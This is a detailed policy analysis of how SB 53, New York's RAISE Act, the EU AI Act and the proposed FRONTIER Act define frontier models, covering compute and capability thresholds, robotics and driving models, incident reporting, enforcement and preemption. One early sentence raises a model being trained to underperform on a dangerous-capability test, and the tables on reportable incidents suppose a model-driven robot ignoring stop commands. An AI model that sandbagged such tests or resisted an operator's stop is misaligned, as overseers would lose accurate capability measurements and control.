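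A developer can also change its model's score. If a law covered every model above 85% on Moonshot's test, it would cover V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, but not K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot removed the hacking material. Rewarding that choice might be good policy, but people who download the weights could try to restore the lost ability with further training. A less scrupulous developer could also train its model to do badly on the test.

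Training cost has most of the weaknesses of compute and is harder to check. At the compute price Heim and Koessler used, V4-Pro's pretraining cost about $6.8 million, so a $100 million threshold would miss it by an even wider margin than the 10^26-operation threshold does. As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more compute, which is an advantage only if the aim is to cover just the frontier.

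New York dropped a clause that covered distillation costing more than $5 million. A similar clause would cover some models that compute and cost thresholds miss. At the same price, $5 million buys about 7.1 × 10^24 operations, so the student model in the earlier example, at $4.9 million, would fall just below the limit. The state would also have to prove where a model's training data came from, and a company that had secretly distilled a rival's model would be unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

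A threshold based on the number of users suits laws about harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a threshold works poorly for catastrophic risk, because a single user of an obscure model could cause a disaster. The developer of an open-weight model also may not know how many people run copies of it.

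Rules based on AI research spending would apply to companies instead of models, so they would cover a big developer's distilled and unreleased models without any argument about whose compute counts. They would also leave out most large firms from other industries, which a general test of company size could include. Outsiders can sometimes check the spending figures, as Epoch AI did for MiniMax and Zhipu using the companies' financial disclosures.

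Which developers a spending threshold covers depends heavily on the amount. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, so a threshold set near Anthropic's spending would exclude both. A lower one could include them. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Zhipu's losses and revenue imply total costs of nearly $800 million, so it would easily meet the first condition. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would meet the second, so DeepSeek would be covered if it had also spent at least $100 million in the past year.

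Arnold and Bernardo favour pairing compute with capability tests, which seems the most promising combination. A state could keep the existing duties at 10^26 and add a much lower threshold, perhaps 5 × 10^24, above which developers would only have to run standard tests for dangerous capabilities and report the scores. High scores could then trigger the other duties. Developers would have to test V4-Pro and K3 but not V4-Flash, which is at 2.5 × 10^24, even though V4-Flash's successor outscored K3.1 Pro at hacking.

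## Robots and vehicles built on foundation models

No state frontier AI law mentions robots or vehicles. But SB 53 defines an AI model as a system whose outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments", and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same phrase for the RAISE Act. A model that moves a robot arm therefore qualifies as an AI model, just as a chatbot does. It is less clear whether it is also a foundation model, and who must report if it hurts someone. The definitions have no special rule for movement, so the answers depend on how a court or regulator reads their general wording.

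### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and produces movements. Developers usually start from a language model that they have also trained on images, because it already connects words such as "watering can" with what the objects look like. They then train it on robot data to connect both with movement.

At each step, software divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these lists alongside the tokens of the instruction and the robot's current joint positions. It then outputs numbers for the motors, such as the target angle for each joint. The robot moves, its cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

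A language model produces tokens, so developers need a way to turn tokens into joint angles. One method divides each joint's range into small steps and gives each step its own token. With 256 steps, a joint that turns through 180 degrees has steps of about 0.7 degrees. Another method attaches a second network that produces smooth movements directly.

Much of the robot data comes from people who steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the model's weights until the movements it outputs resemble the recorded ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a version that runs on the robot, lists images, text, and robot sensor and action data as training data. The model's only output is "robot actions as numerical values".

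Robots often use a separate model for planning. Google DeepMind's planning model interprets a request, works out the steps, passes them to the action model and tracks progress (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). It is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, separately trained models have separate compute totals, so a robot's planner could be a frontier model even if its action model is not.

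### Five cases

The table applies SB 53 to five kinds of robot or vehicle. The results should be the same under New York's law for models with the necessary connection to the state.

| Case | Foundation model? | Whose compute matters | Who must report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's robotics model, built on its own frontier model | Probably | The laboratory's, including the original training | The laboratory |
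| A robot maker's fine-tuned version of another company's frontier model | Probably | For the robot maker's status, only its own | Possibly the original developer, but not the robot maker |
| A robot maker's own smaller model | Arguable | The robot maker's, which is far below the threshold | Nobody |
| A general language model steering a robot through an interface | Yes | The model developer's | The model developer |
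| A driving-only model from an affiliate of a large frontier developer | No | Makes no difference | Nobody |

### A laboratory's own robotics model

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

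Google DeepMind (2025) built the earlier 1.5 robotics models on its main Gemini family. If it did the same for 2.5, and training the Gemini model took more than 10^26 operations, then 2.5 is over the threshold however little robot training it needed, because a developer must count the compute from its own original training run. If it instead started from Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models, as it did for On-Device 2, the total is probably much lower.

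A robotics model built on Gemini would have broad training data and could adapt to many tasks, but it might not meet the "generality of output" part of the foundation model test. Google could argue that a model that produces only motor commands has a single, narrow kind of output. California could reply, more persuasively, that the act treats influence on physical environments as an ordinary result of a model's output, and that a model able to serve food, tie a bow and pipette liquids is general in any normal sense of the word.

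Even if Google won that argument, it might still have to publish a transparency report. The duty also covers substantially modified versions of a frontier model, and the act does not explicitly require the modified version to be general. A robotics version of Gemini would be a substantial modification.

The duty to publish also depends on who can use the model. 宋 reports that Google has opened Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners, which probably counts as deployment. The Mercedes pilot might not have counted by itself, because it was a proof of concept and Google could say its main purpose was evaluation. Google could make a similar argument about On-Device 2, which it gives only to selected testers.

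If the robotics model is a frontier model, Google's framework must also cover its catastrophic risks. The pipetting test is relevant because SB 53's catastrophic risks include expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon. For someone who lacks the manual skill, a capable robot could carry out a laboratory procedure that a chatbot can only describe.

### A robot maker that fine-tunes another company's model

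A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer, on the best reading of SB 53, only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. Robot makers come nowhere near this. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples in most cases. Suppose each example lasts 30 seconds, and the model takes ten steps a second and processes 1,000 tokens at each step:

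200 × 30 × 10 × 1,000 = 6 × 10^7 tokens

If the model has three billion active parameters and goes through the examples 20 times, the training takes:

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^7 × 20 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19

This is less than a millionth of the threshold, and longer training would still leave the total below it. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved markedly after a few weeks of further training, according to 宋. Three weeks on 1,000 A100 chips at 40% utilisation would come to about 2.3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of the threshold.

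The robot maker therefore has no duties under SB 53, although it usually knows more than anyone else about what its robots do. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is unclear whether a copy that the robot maker has changed is still the developer's model. The case for a duty to report is strong if the developer runs the model on its own servers or fine-tuned it as a service. It is much weaker if the robot maker downloaded open weights and trained them itself.

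The original developer may also never hear about an injury. Its reporting deadline runs from the day it discovers the incident, and SB 53 does not require the robot maker to notify the developer. A developer that licenses models to robot makers could require them by contract to report injuries to it. The robot maker or an injured worker can also report directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, which the act requires to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

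### A robot maker's own smaller model

Suppose a robot maker trains a model with ten billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens of text, images and robot recordings:

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23

This is 0.6% of the state threshold, so the company has no duties under SB 53, regardless of its revenue or how many robots it sells. To pass 10^26 operations with a model of this size, it would need to train on about 1.7 × 10^15 tokens. At the previous example's rate of 10,000 tokens per second of robot time, that is about 5,300 years of recordings. A company could reach the threshold with fewer recordings by reusing them, simulating robots or training a larger model, but it would still have to spend as much on computing as a frontier laboratory does.

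Whether such a model is a foundation model depends largely on its training data. One trained only on recordings of robots folding clothes does not qualify. The model in the example is more likely to qualify because its training data also included text and images on many subjects, but in the American states the compute test means the answer has no practical effect.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the robot maker still has to comply with workplace safety and product liability law. These laws are better suited than a law on catastrophic risk to the usual dangers of a robot, such as crushing a hand.

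### A general language model that steers a robot

General language models can now control robots without robot-specific training. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks results on robot-control benchmarks, such models ranked first and second in November, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model practised five times on each of ten tasks and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at each task in new rooms and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. The models could walk the robot to a goal and play a tune on a toy piano, but they put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack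 in 90 attempts, and no model finished loading the laundry.

The practice did not change the models' weights. The notes and code were just extra input, so they added nothing to training compute. A foundation model has the same legal status whether it steers a robot or answers questions in a chat window. If GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is very likely for a leading model in late 2026, OpenAI has to report critical safety incidents that occur when customers connect it to robots. The customer and the company that wrote the interface have no duties under these laws.

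A large developer should also consider robots in its framework, even if it never intended its model to control them. Catastrophic risks count if they are foreseeable, and a developer would struggle to argue that robot control was unforeseeable after public benchmarks have measured how well its model does it.

Developers can restrict how customers use their models. Google DeepMind, for example, bars customers from using its planning model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. A developer must still report an injury that follows a loss of control, even if the customer broke these terms.

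### A driving-only model

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the same parent company as Google, so the two are affiliates. A fleet of cars can collect driving data all day, so a driving model could reach the compute threshold more easily than a robot arm's model. Even if Waymo trained a driving model from scratch on recordings from its cars, using 2 × 10^26 operations, the result would not be a frontier model. Its data would cover only traffic and its output would only steer a car, so it would fail the foundation model test for the same reasons as the chess program.

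Waymo's connection to Google makes no difference, because the affiliate rule affects only the revenue test.

The answer is less certain if the driving model started as a Gemini model. It would have learned from very broad data, and its weights might retain abilities unrelated to driving. But a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", and the designers of a driving model want it only to drive. The driving model should therefore fall outside the definition, unlike a robotics model intended for hundreds of tasks. If Google made and deployed the driving version, California could again argue that it was a substantially modified version of a frontier model. If Waymo did the fine-tuning, it would probably have used far too little compute to become a frontier developer.

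If a car has a frontier language model that talks to passengers and a separate model that drives, SB 53 covers only the language model. That changes if the language model gives the driving model instructions, because losing control of the language model could then cause a crash.

### When an injury is reportable

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes the death or bodily injury of even one person. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's text has the same rule on loss of control. In the table, a frontier model controls the machine in every case except the last.

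| Event | Reportable in California? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot ignores a command to stop and breaks a worker's arm | Yes | Loss of control caused bodily injury |
| A robot ignores a command to stop and destroys $2 million of equipment | No | Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion |
| A hacker alters the model's weights, and the robot injures someone | Yes | Unauthorised modification of the weights resulted in bodily injury |
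| A robot misjudges a distance and knocks a worker over | Unclear | The act does not define loss of control |
| A motor fails and the robot's arm falls on a worker | No | The fault was in the machine, and nobody lost control of the model |
| A car with a driving-only model hits a pedestrian | No | The driving model is not a frontier model |

The fourth event is likely to be the most common of those involving a frontier model, but the act's findings give little guidance on how to classify it. They list loss of control as an example of "malicious uses and malfunctions", which suggests that a model can be out of control without deliberately resisting its operator. But if every malfunction counted as loss of control, the developer would have to report even a bruise caused by a malfunctioning robot. A sensible middle position is to ask whether the operator could still direct or stop the model.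 Under that test, a robot that knocked someone over would be out of control if it kept moving after a command to stop, but not if it halted. Until California clarifies this, a cautious developer would report serious injuries in either case.

A robot injury may also trigger the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, because thousands of robots can run the same model. If a faulty update makes one warehouse robot fail to stop on command, other robots with that update may fail the same way.

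### Mass accidents and material contribution

A robot accident can injure more than 50 people without being a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Suppose a factory robot misreads a label and mixes two chemicals, and the gas seriously injures 60 workers. That is enough injuries to meet the definition's threshold, but the accident must also involve one of the kinds of conduct the definition lists. The closest is unsupervised conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. Those crimes generally require some form of intent, so misreading a label probably doesn't qualify. A large developer's framework could therefore omit this risk, although the developer might still have to report the accident as a loss of control.

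The exclusion for harm to which a frontier model did not materially contribute is important for robots because several programs usually share the work. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller that turns simple commands into movements.

Suppose a language model tells a group of heavy robots to move some pallets, and another company's controller routes the robots through a crowd, injuring people. If the order was reasonable and the controller failed to detect the people, the language model probably did not materially contribute to the harm. It did materially contribute if the robots' cameras showed it the crowd and it ordered the robots to continue.

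Delays make the question harder. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on using language models to operate robots, notes that the models are slow to issue commands because of thinking time and the limits of internet connections. A language model might therefore order a robot to stop too late. If the robot's designer relied on the model for emergency stops, the delay could count as a material contribution. If a separate safety system was supposed to stop the robot, that system is the more natural cause.

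This exclusion applies only to catastrophic risk. A developer must still report an injury to one person if loss of control of the model caused it. The developer therefore cannot avoid reporting a broken arm just by showing that other software was also involved.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity has the same limit. A military robot's planned use of force is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But if an Army contractor lost control of a frontier model in training and a soldier was hurt, the model's developer would have to report it. The main exception is that the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

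### Action models in the EU

The EU's rules are relevant to Gemini Robotics 2.5 because the Mercedes pilot took place at factories in Germany and Hungary. The European Commission's test for general-purpose models requires that a model can generate language, images or video. A model like On-Device 2, which outputs only robot actions, does not meet that requirement, regardless of its compute.

That does not settle its status, because the test is "not an absolute rule", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission sees the ability to generate language, which an action model lacks, as a strong sign of general-purpose capabilities.

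The evidence is mixed on whether On-Device 2 is a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Google DeepMind describes it as supporting a wide range of tasks, scenes and types of robot, which fits the Act's definition well. But the company also says that the model struggles with tasks unlike its training data and has been tested mainly on standing, two-armed robots. If a later model could do most household and factory jobs, the case for classifying it as general-purpose would be strong, and the Commission would find it hard to justify excluding it just because its outputs are motor commands.

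The output test matters most for a robot maker that trains its own action model from scratch. The model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10^23 operations, would meet the compute part of the EU's test but not the output part. If it could also explain its actions in words, it would meet both. Developers might therefore have a small incentive to remove the language output, which would make the robot's behaviour harder to understand.

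A laboratory that builds an action model on its own language model may not be able to use the output test to exempt the action model, because the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. Google would have to argue that Gemini Robotics 2.5 had become a separate model. That argument would not exempt the planning model, because it produces text.

A robot maker that fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model would rarely use a third of the compute used to train the original, so it would not normally become a provider. Small models can be exceptions. For example, one robotics model in Heim and Koessler's figures took more compute to fine-tune than to pretrain. If another company had pretrained that model, the developer that fine-tuned it would be well above the one-third guideline, provided the result was still general-purpose.

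The EU also defines incidents differently. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to a person's health, even without a loss of control. If a robot running such a model misjudged a distance and fractured a worker's skull, the incident would meet the EU definition, although its status in California would be unclear. A minor bruise would not be serious enough in the EU, even if the robot had ignored a command to stop.

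### EU machinery and vehicle law

A finished robot falls under different EU rules from the model inside it. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that, under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation, which include most industrial robots. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the final vote, said this moved industrial AI toward product safety law. The firm advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear.

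This change should not release the developer of a general-purpose model from its own duties, which apply whether a customer puts the model in a robot or a chatbot. A robot maker in Germany may therefore have to meet machinery rules for the robot, while the American laboratory that developed the robot's model meets the AI Act's rules for the model.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether an AI system is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Automating a task or being part of a regulated product is not enough. A model that only controls a robot moving boxes would therefore not be a safety component, even if a mistake could crush someone.

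A model that stops a robot when a person comes close is more likely to qualify. Google DeepMind's planning model can do this, according to Parada, but the company's terms bar safety-critical uses. A robot maker that relied on the model as its main protection for nearby workers could break those terms and become subject to stricter EU rules.

Manufacturers need approval under the EU's separate vehicle law before they can sell a car, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to cars directly. A driving-only model is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, so vehicle regulators, not the Commission's AI Office, would normally be responsible for its safety.

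## Who decides doubtful cases and how the definitions can change

A developer must first apply the definitions itself to decide whether a state frontier AI law covers it, because California and New York have no procedure for getting an official answer in advance. If the attorney general disagrees, the state can sue and a court will decide. In the EU, providers must notify the Commission, which can also designate models on its own initiative.

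### How a doubtful case reaches a court

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue estimates that its newest model took 0.97 × 10^26 operations to train, but leaves out a failed run that would put the total over the threshold. It concludes that it is not a frontier developer and publishes nothing. California does not require it to file or disclose the estimate, and outsiders can rarely calculate the total accurately enough to challenge it.

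SB 53 might not protect an employee who reports the company to the state, because its whistleblower protections bind only frontier developers, and whether the company is one is in dispute. The employee could fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law.

If the attorney general sued, the state would have to prove that the company had passed the compute threshold. The training records would probably establish the number of operations, leaving the court to decide whether the failed run counted.

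The state has less reason to sue over whether a start-up counts as a frontier developer, since the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. In California, the question could come up in a retaliation case, because employees can bring one against a frontier developer of any size. The first court ruling on the compute test might therefore come in an employment dispute. New York's act gives private parties no right to sue, so this could not happen there.

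New York gives officials an earlier chance to disagree with a company. After notice and a hearing, the Department of Financial Services can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. A company that thought it was below a threshold could argue its case at the hearing, and the low fine would make this a cheap way to test a definition.

The penalty in a suit by New York's attorney general is much larger and depends on the severity of the violation. An honest counting error should reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. The good-faith exception in the New York State Senate's text covers misleading statements but not a failure to publish a framework. The attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes.

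In response to the complaint about its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended its compliance with SB 53 and did not deny that the law covered it, so the complaint did not test California's definitions. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while government bodies verify their claims. But a company that considers itself exempt discloses nothing to verify, so the state mostly has to trust companies' own judgments about whether the law covers them.

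The table compares the three states with the EU. The Illinois entry on enforcement comes from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| Law | First decision | Who can correct it | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer | Attorney general, by suing | Legislature |
| New York | Developer | Department of Financial Services, after a hearing; attorney general, by suing | Legislature |
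| Illinois | Developer | Attorney general, by suing | Legislature |
| EU | Provider | Commission | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |

### What New York's rulemaking power covers

The office that runs the RAISE Act can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The act does not mention changing the definitions, and an agency with the power to implement a statute normally cannot rewrite it. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million therefore remain in place until the legislature changes them. The office can probably still clarify unclear terms, and the act expressly lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

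| Possible rule | Within the office's power? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failed training runs do not count toward training compute | Probably | It settles a detail that the act leaves open |
| Owning 25% of a developer normally amounts to control | Probably | It explains a term in the definition of an affiliate |
| Large developers must report each frontier model's training compute | Probably | It is an additional reporting requirement |
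| Companies just below 10^26 operations must report their totals | Doubtful | The act applies only to frontier models |
| The threshold is 10^25 operations | No | It contradicts the statute |

A counting rule could have influence outside New York because California defines a frontier model in the same words. California's courts would not have to follow the rule, but it might be the only official interpretation available. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement on the New York State Senate's website, presents the office and its power to issue rules as a protection that California's law lacks.

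From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the Legislature can adopt a change. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general change the law's scope by regulation.

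The act also sets an aim for each definition, according to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology. The first should cover models at the frontier of AI development, the second developers who are themselves at the frontier, and the third "well-resourced" frontier developers. These aims support raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. If the department wanted to lower the threshold to cover dangerous models trained with little compute, it would have to rely on the act's broader purposes.

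The review does not cover the definitions of a foundation model, an affiliate or deployment. The department therefore has no clear mandate to decide how general a robotics model's output must be for it to count as a foundation model, or how large a shareholding amounts to control.

The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government when making its recommendations. It must also apply four other criteria. The table shows how the present thresholds perform against them.

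| Criterion | 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Similar thresholds in federal or international rules | Same as South Korea's, but ten times the EU's | No equivalent in the EU's rules |
| Early determination | Good for a planned pretraining run, but poor if the developer decides on more reinforcement learning later | Final only when the calendar year ends, though most companies can predict it |
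| Simplicity | Simple far from the threshold, difficult close to it | Simple, except for some affiliates and acquisitions |
| Outside verification | Poor | Good for listed companies, weaker for private ones |

The department has no single international standard to copy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that governments' approaches to frontier AI have converged but still differ in which models and companies they cover.

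The compute threshold's main weakness is that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model meets it. The most useful change would be to require developers to report each frontier model's training compute and how they counted it. The Legislature could also add counting rules like the EU's, which would make the definition longer but close cases easier to decide.

The department accepted comments on the three definitions through an online form until the end of May 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. California's official page for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none in August 2026.

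California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so even if the Legislature promptly accepts a recommendation from the first report, the change would usually apply only from January 2028. By then, the largest training runs may be several times larger than when the department reported. An urgency bill can take effect sooner, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

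### New York's second RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion doing so over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A spending test would cover well-funded companies that have little revenue because they have not yet released a product.

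Covered companies would have to report each quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and state-licensed examiners would assess their safety practices. The state could also limit the computing power they used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

On 2 November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative term ends.

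### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a bipartisan group led by Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and uses nearly the same definition of a foundation model. It replaces the states' revenue test with a combined test of revenue and AI development spending, and adds a third tier of developer. The figures in the table include affiliates.

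| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

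A developer's status could change on the first day of any month, instead of each January as in the states.

The next table applies the current laws and the two bills to four invented companies, all of which have trained a frontier model. It assumes that the RAISE Act 2.0 would keep New York's present definition of a frontier model.

| Company | State laws now | RAISE Act 2.0 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
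| Retailer with $40 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $200 million on AI in three years | Large | Not covered | Basic tier |
| Laboratory with no revenue that has spent $2 billion | Basic tier | Covered | Basic tier |
| AI company with $300 million in yearly revenue that has spent $3 billion | Basic tier | Covered | Large |
| AI company with $10 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $40 billion | Large | Covered | Very large |

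The FRONTIER Act would require little of the laboratory, however much it spent, because its revenue is below $50 million. The RAISE Act 2.0 would close that gap. Both bills would require less of the retailer than of companies that spend heavily on AI. This is a better fit than the states' revenue test for the aim of regulating companies at the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act would also make the compute threshold matter more to small companies, because any frontier developer that broke the transparency or reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count separately.

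Some of the bill's definitions would cause new disputes. Like Illinois, the bill leaves out California's requirement that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. This omission strengthens the argument for counting compute inherited from another company.

Its definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", whereas New York's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Under a literal reading, a parent company that directly owned a laboratory would not be its affiliate, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count.

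A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls the thresholds adjustable but omits this limit. The official would have to review them at least every two years and consider improvements in training efficiency. But such improvements are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. If the official raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, Grok-3, which was trained with 4.6 × 10^26, would no longer count as a frontier model.

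The bill's emergency powers could apply to some models with much less training compute. The Secretary of Commerce could order a suspension of work on a frontier model, or of its use, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The order could therefore cover a distilled model whose own training took only 10^24 operations. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so it might not bind an unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights.

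The House referred the bill to two committees, according to Restrepo. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The June draft and the executive order

The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the broader proposal in June. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

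Law360's summary gives no figure that defines a large developer. The draft would bar state laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's bar has no end date, but the draft's bar could cover more subjects. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

President Trump has also issued an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. The director can presumably change it much faster than a legislature could. A sudden change would be less of a risk to companies than under a mandatory law, because they can decline to take part.

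### If Congress adopts its own definition

A federal definition would not automatically change the states' definitions. If Congress adopted one without overriding state law, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend aligning with it as far as SB 53's purposes allowed, but the Legislature could refuse. The department would have to consider a figure chosen by the director of the National Security Agency as federal guidance, but it would not have to recommend aligning with that figure unless a federal law or regulation adopted it.

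The FRONTIER Act would go further and preempt, or override, much of state law. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. SB 53's definitions would remain in the statute but lose most of their effect.

California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since they already existed when Congress acted. A developer would reply that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing laws. The developer has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" from the bill.

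The bill would also preempt state laws covering developers that it does not regulate itself. Its own duties start at 10^26 operations, but its bar on state laws protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state could not require incident reports about catastrophic risk from the developer of an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though federal law would not require them either. The state also could not set a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^24 operations, for reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests.

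There might also be a period when neither state nor federal law requires large developers to publish a framework. The bar on state laws has no delayed start date, but these developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework.

California and Illinois could probably keep their whistleblower provisions, because protection against retaliation is not one of the three areas. Courts would still need the state definitions to apply those provisions. The bill also preserves state rules on protecting minors and general laws that do not target AI developers.

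In December 2025, a White House executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks it is unclear whether such a standard could survive a legal challenge without clear authority from Congress.

### Fixed numbers or delegated updates

Fixed statutory thresholds give developers certainty. A company planning a long training run at 8 × 10^25 operations needs to know that the threshold will not fall to 5 × 10^25 before the run ends. Fixed thresholds also limit officials, who might move them to spare a favoured company or burden a critic. Legislators have to change a statutory threshold in public and can lose their seats over it.

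The main argument for letting an agency update the thresholds is that it can act quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". A fixed compute threshold is itself a prescriptive rule and becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient.

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but it has not yet done so. Delegating this power to an agency does not guarantee quick updates, because the agency may hesitate for the same political reasons as a legislature.

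A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting an agency move the threshold in either direction within fixed limits, such as 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. With that protection, there is little reason to allow only increases. The legislature could also exempt training runs already under way when the threshold fell.

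The case for delegating the counting rules is stronger, because whether a failed run or synthetic data counts is a technical question. An official answer would also give developers more certainty than the current statutes do.
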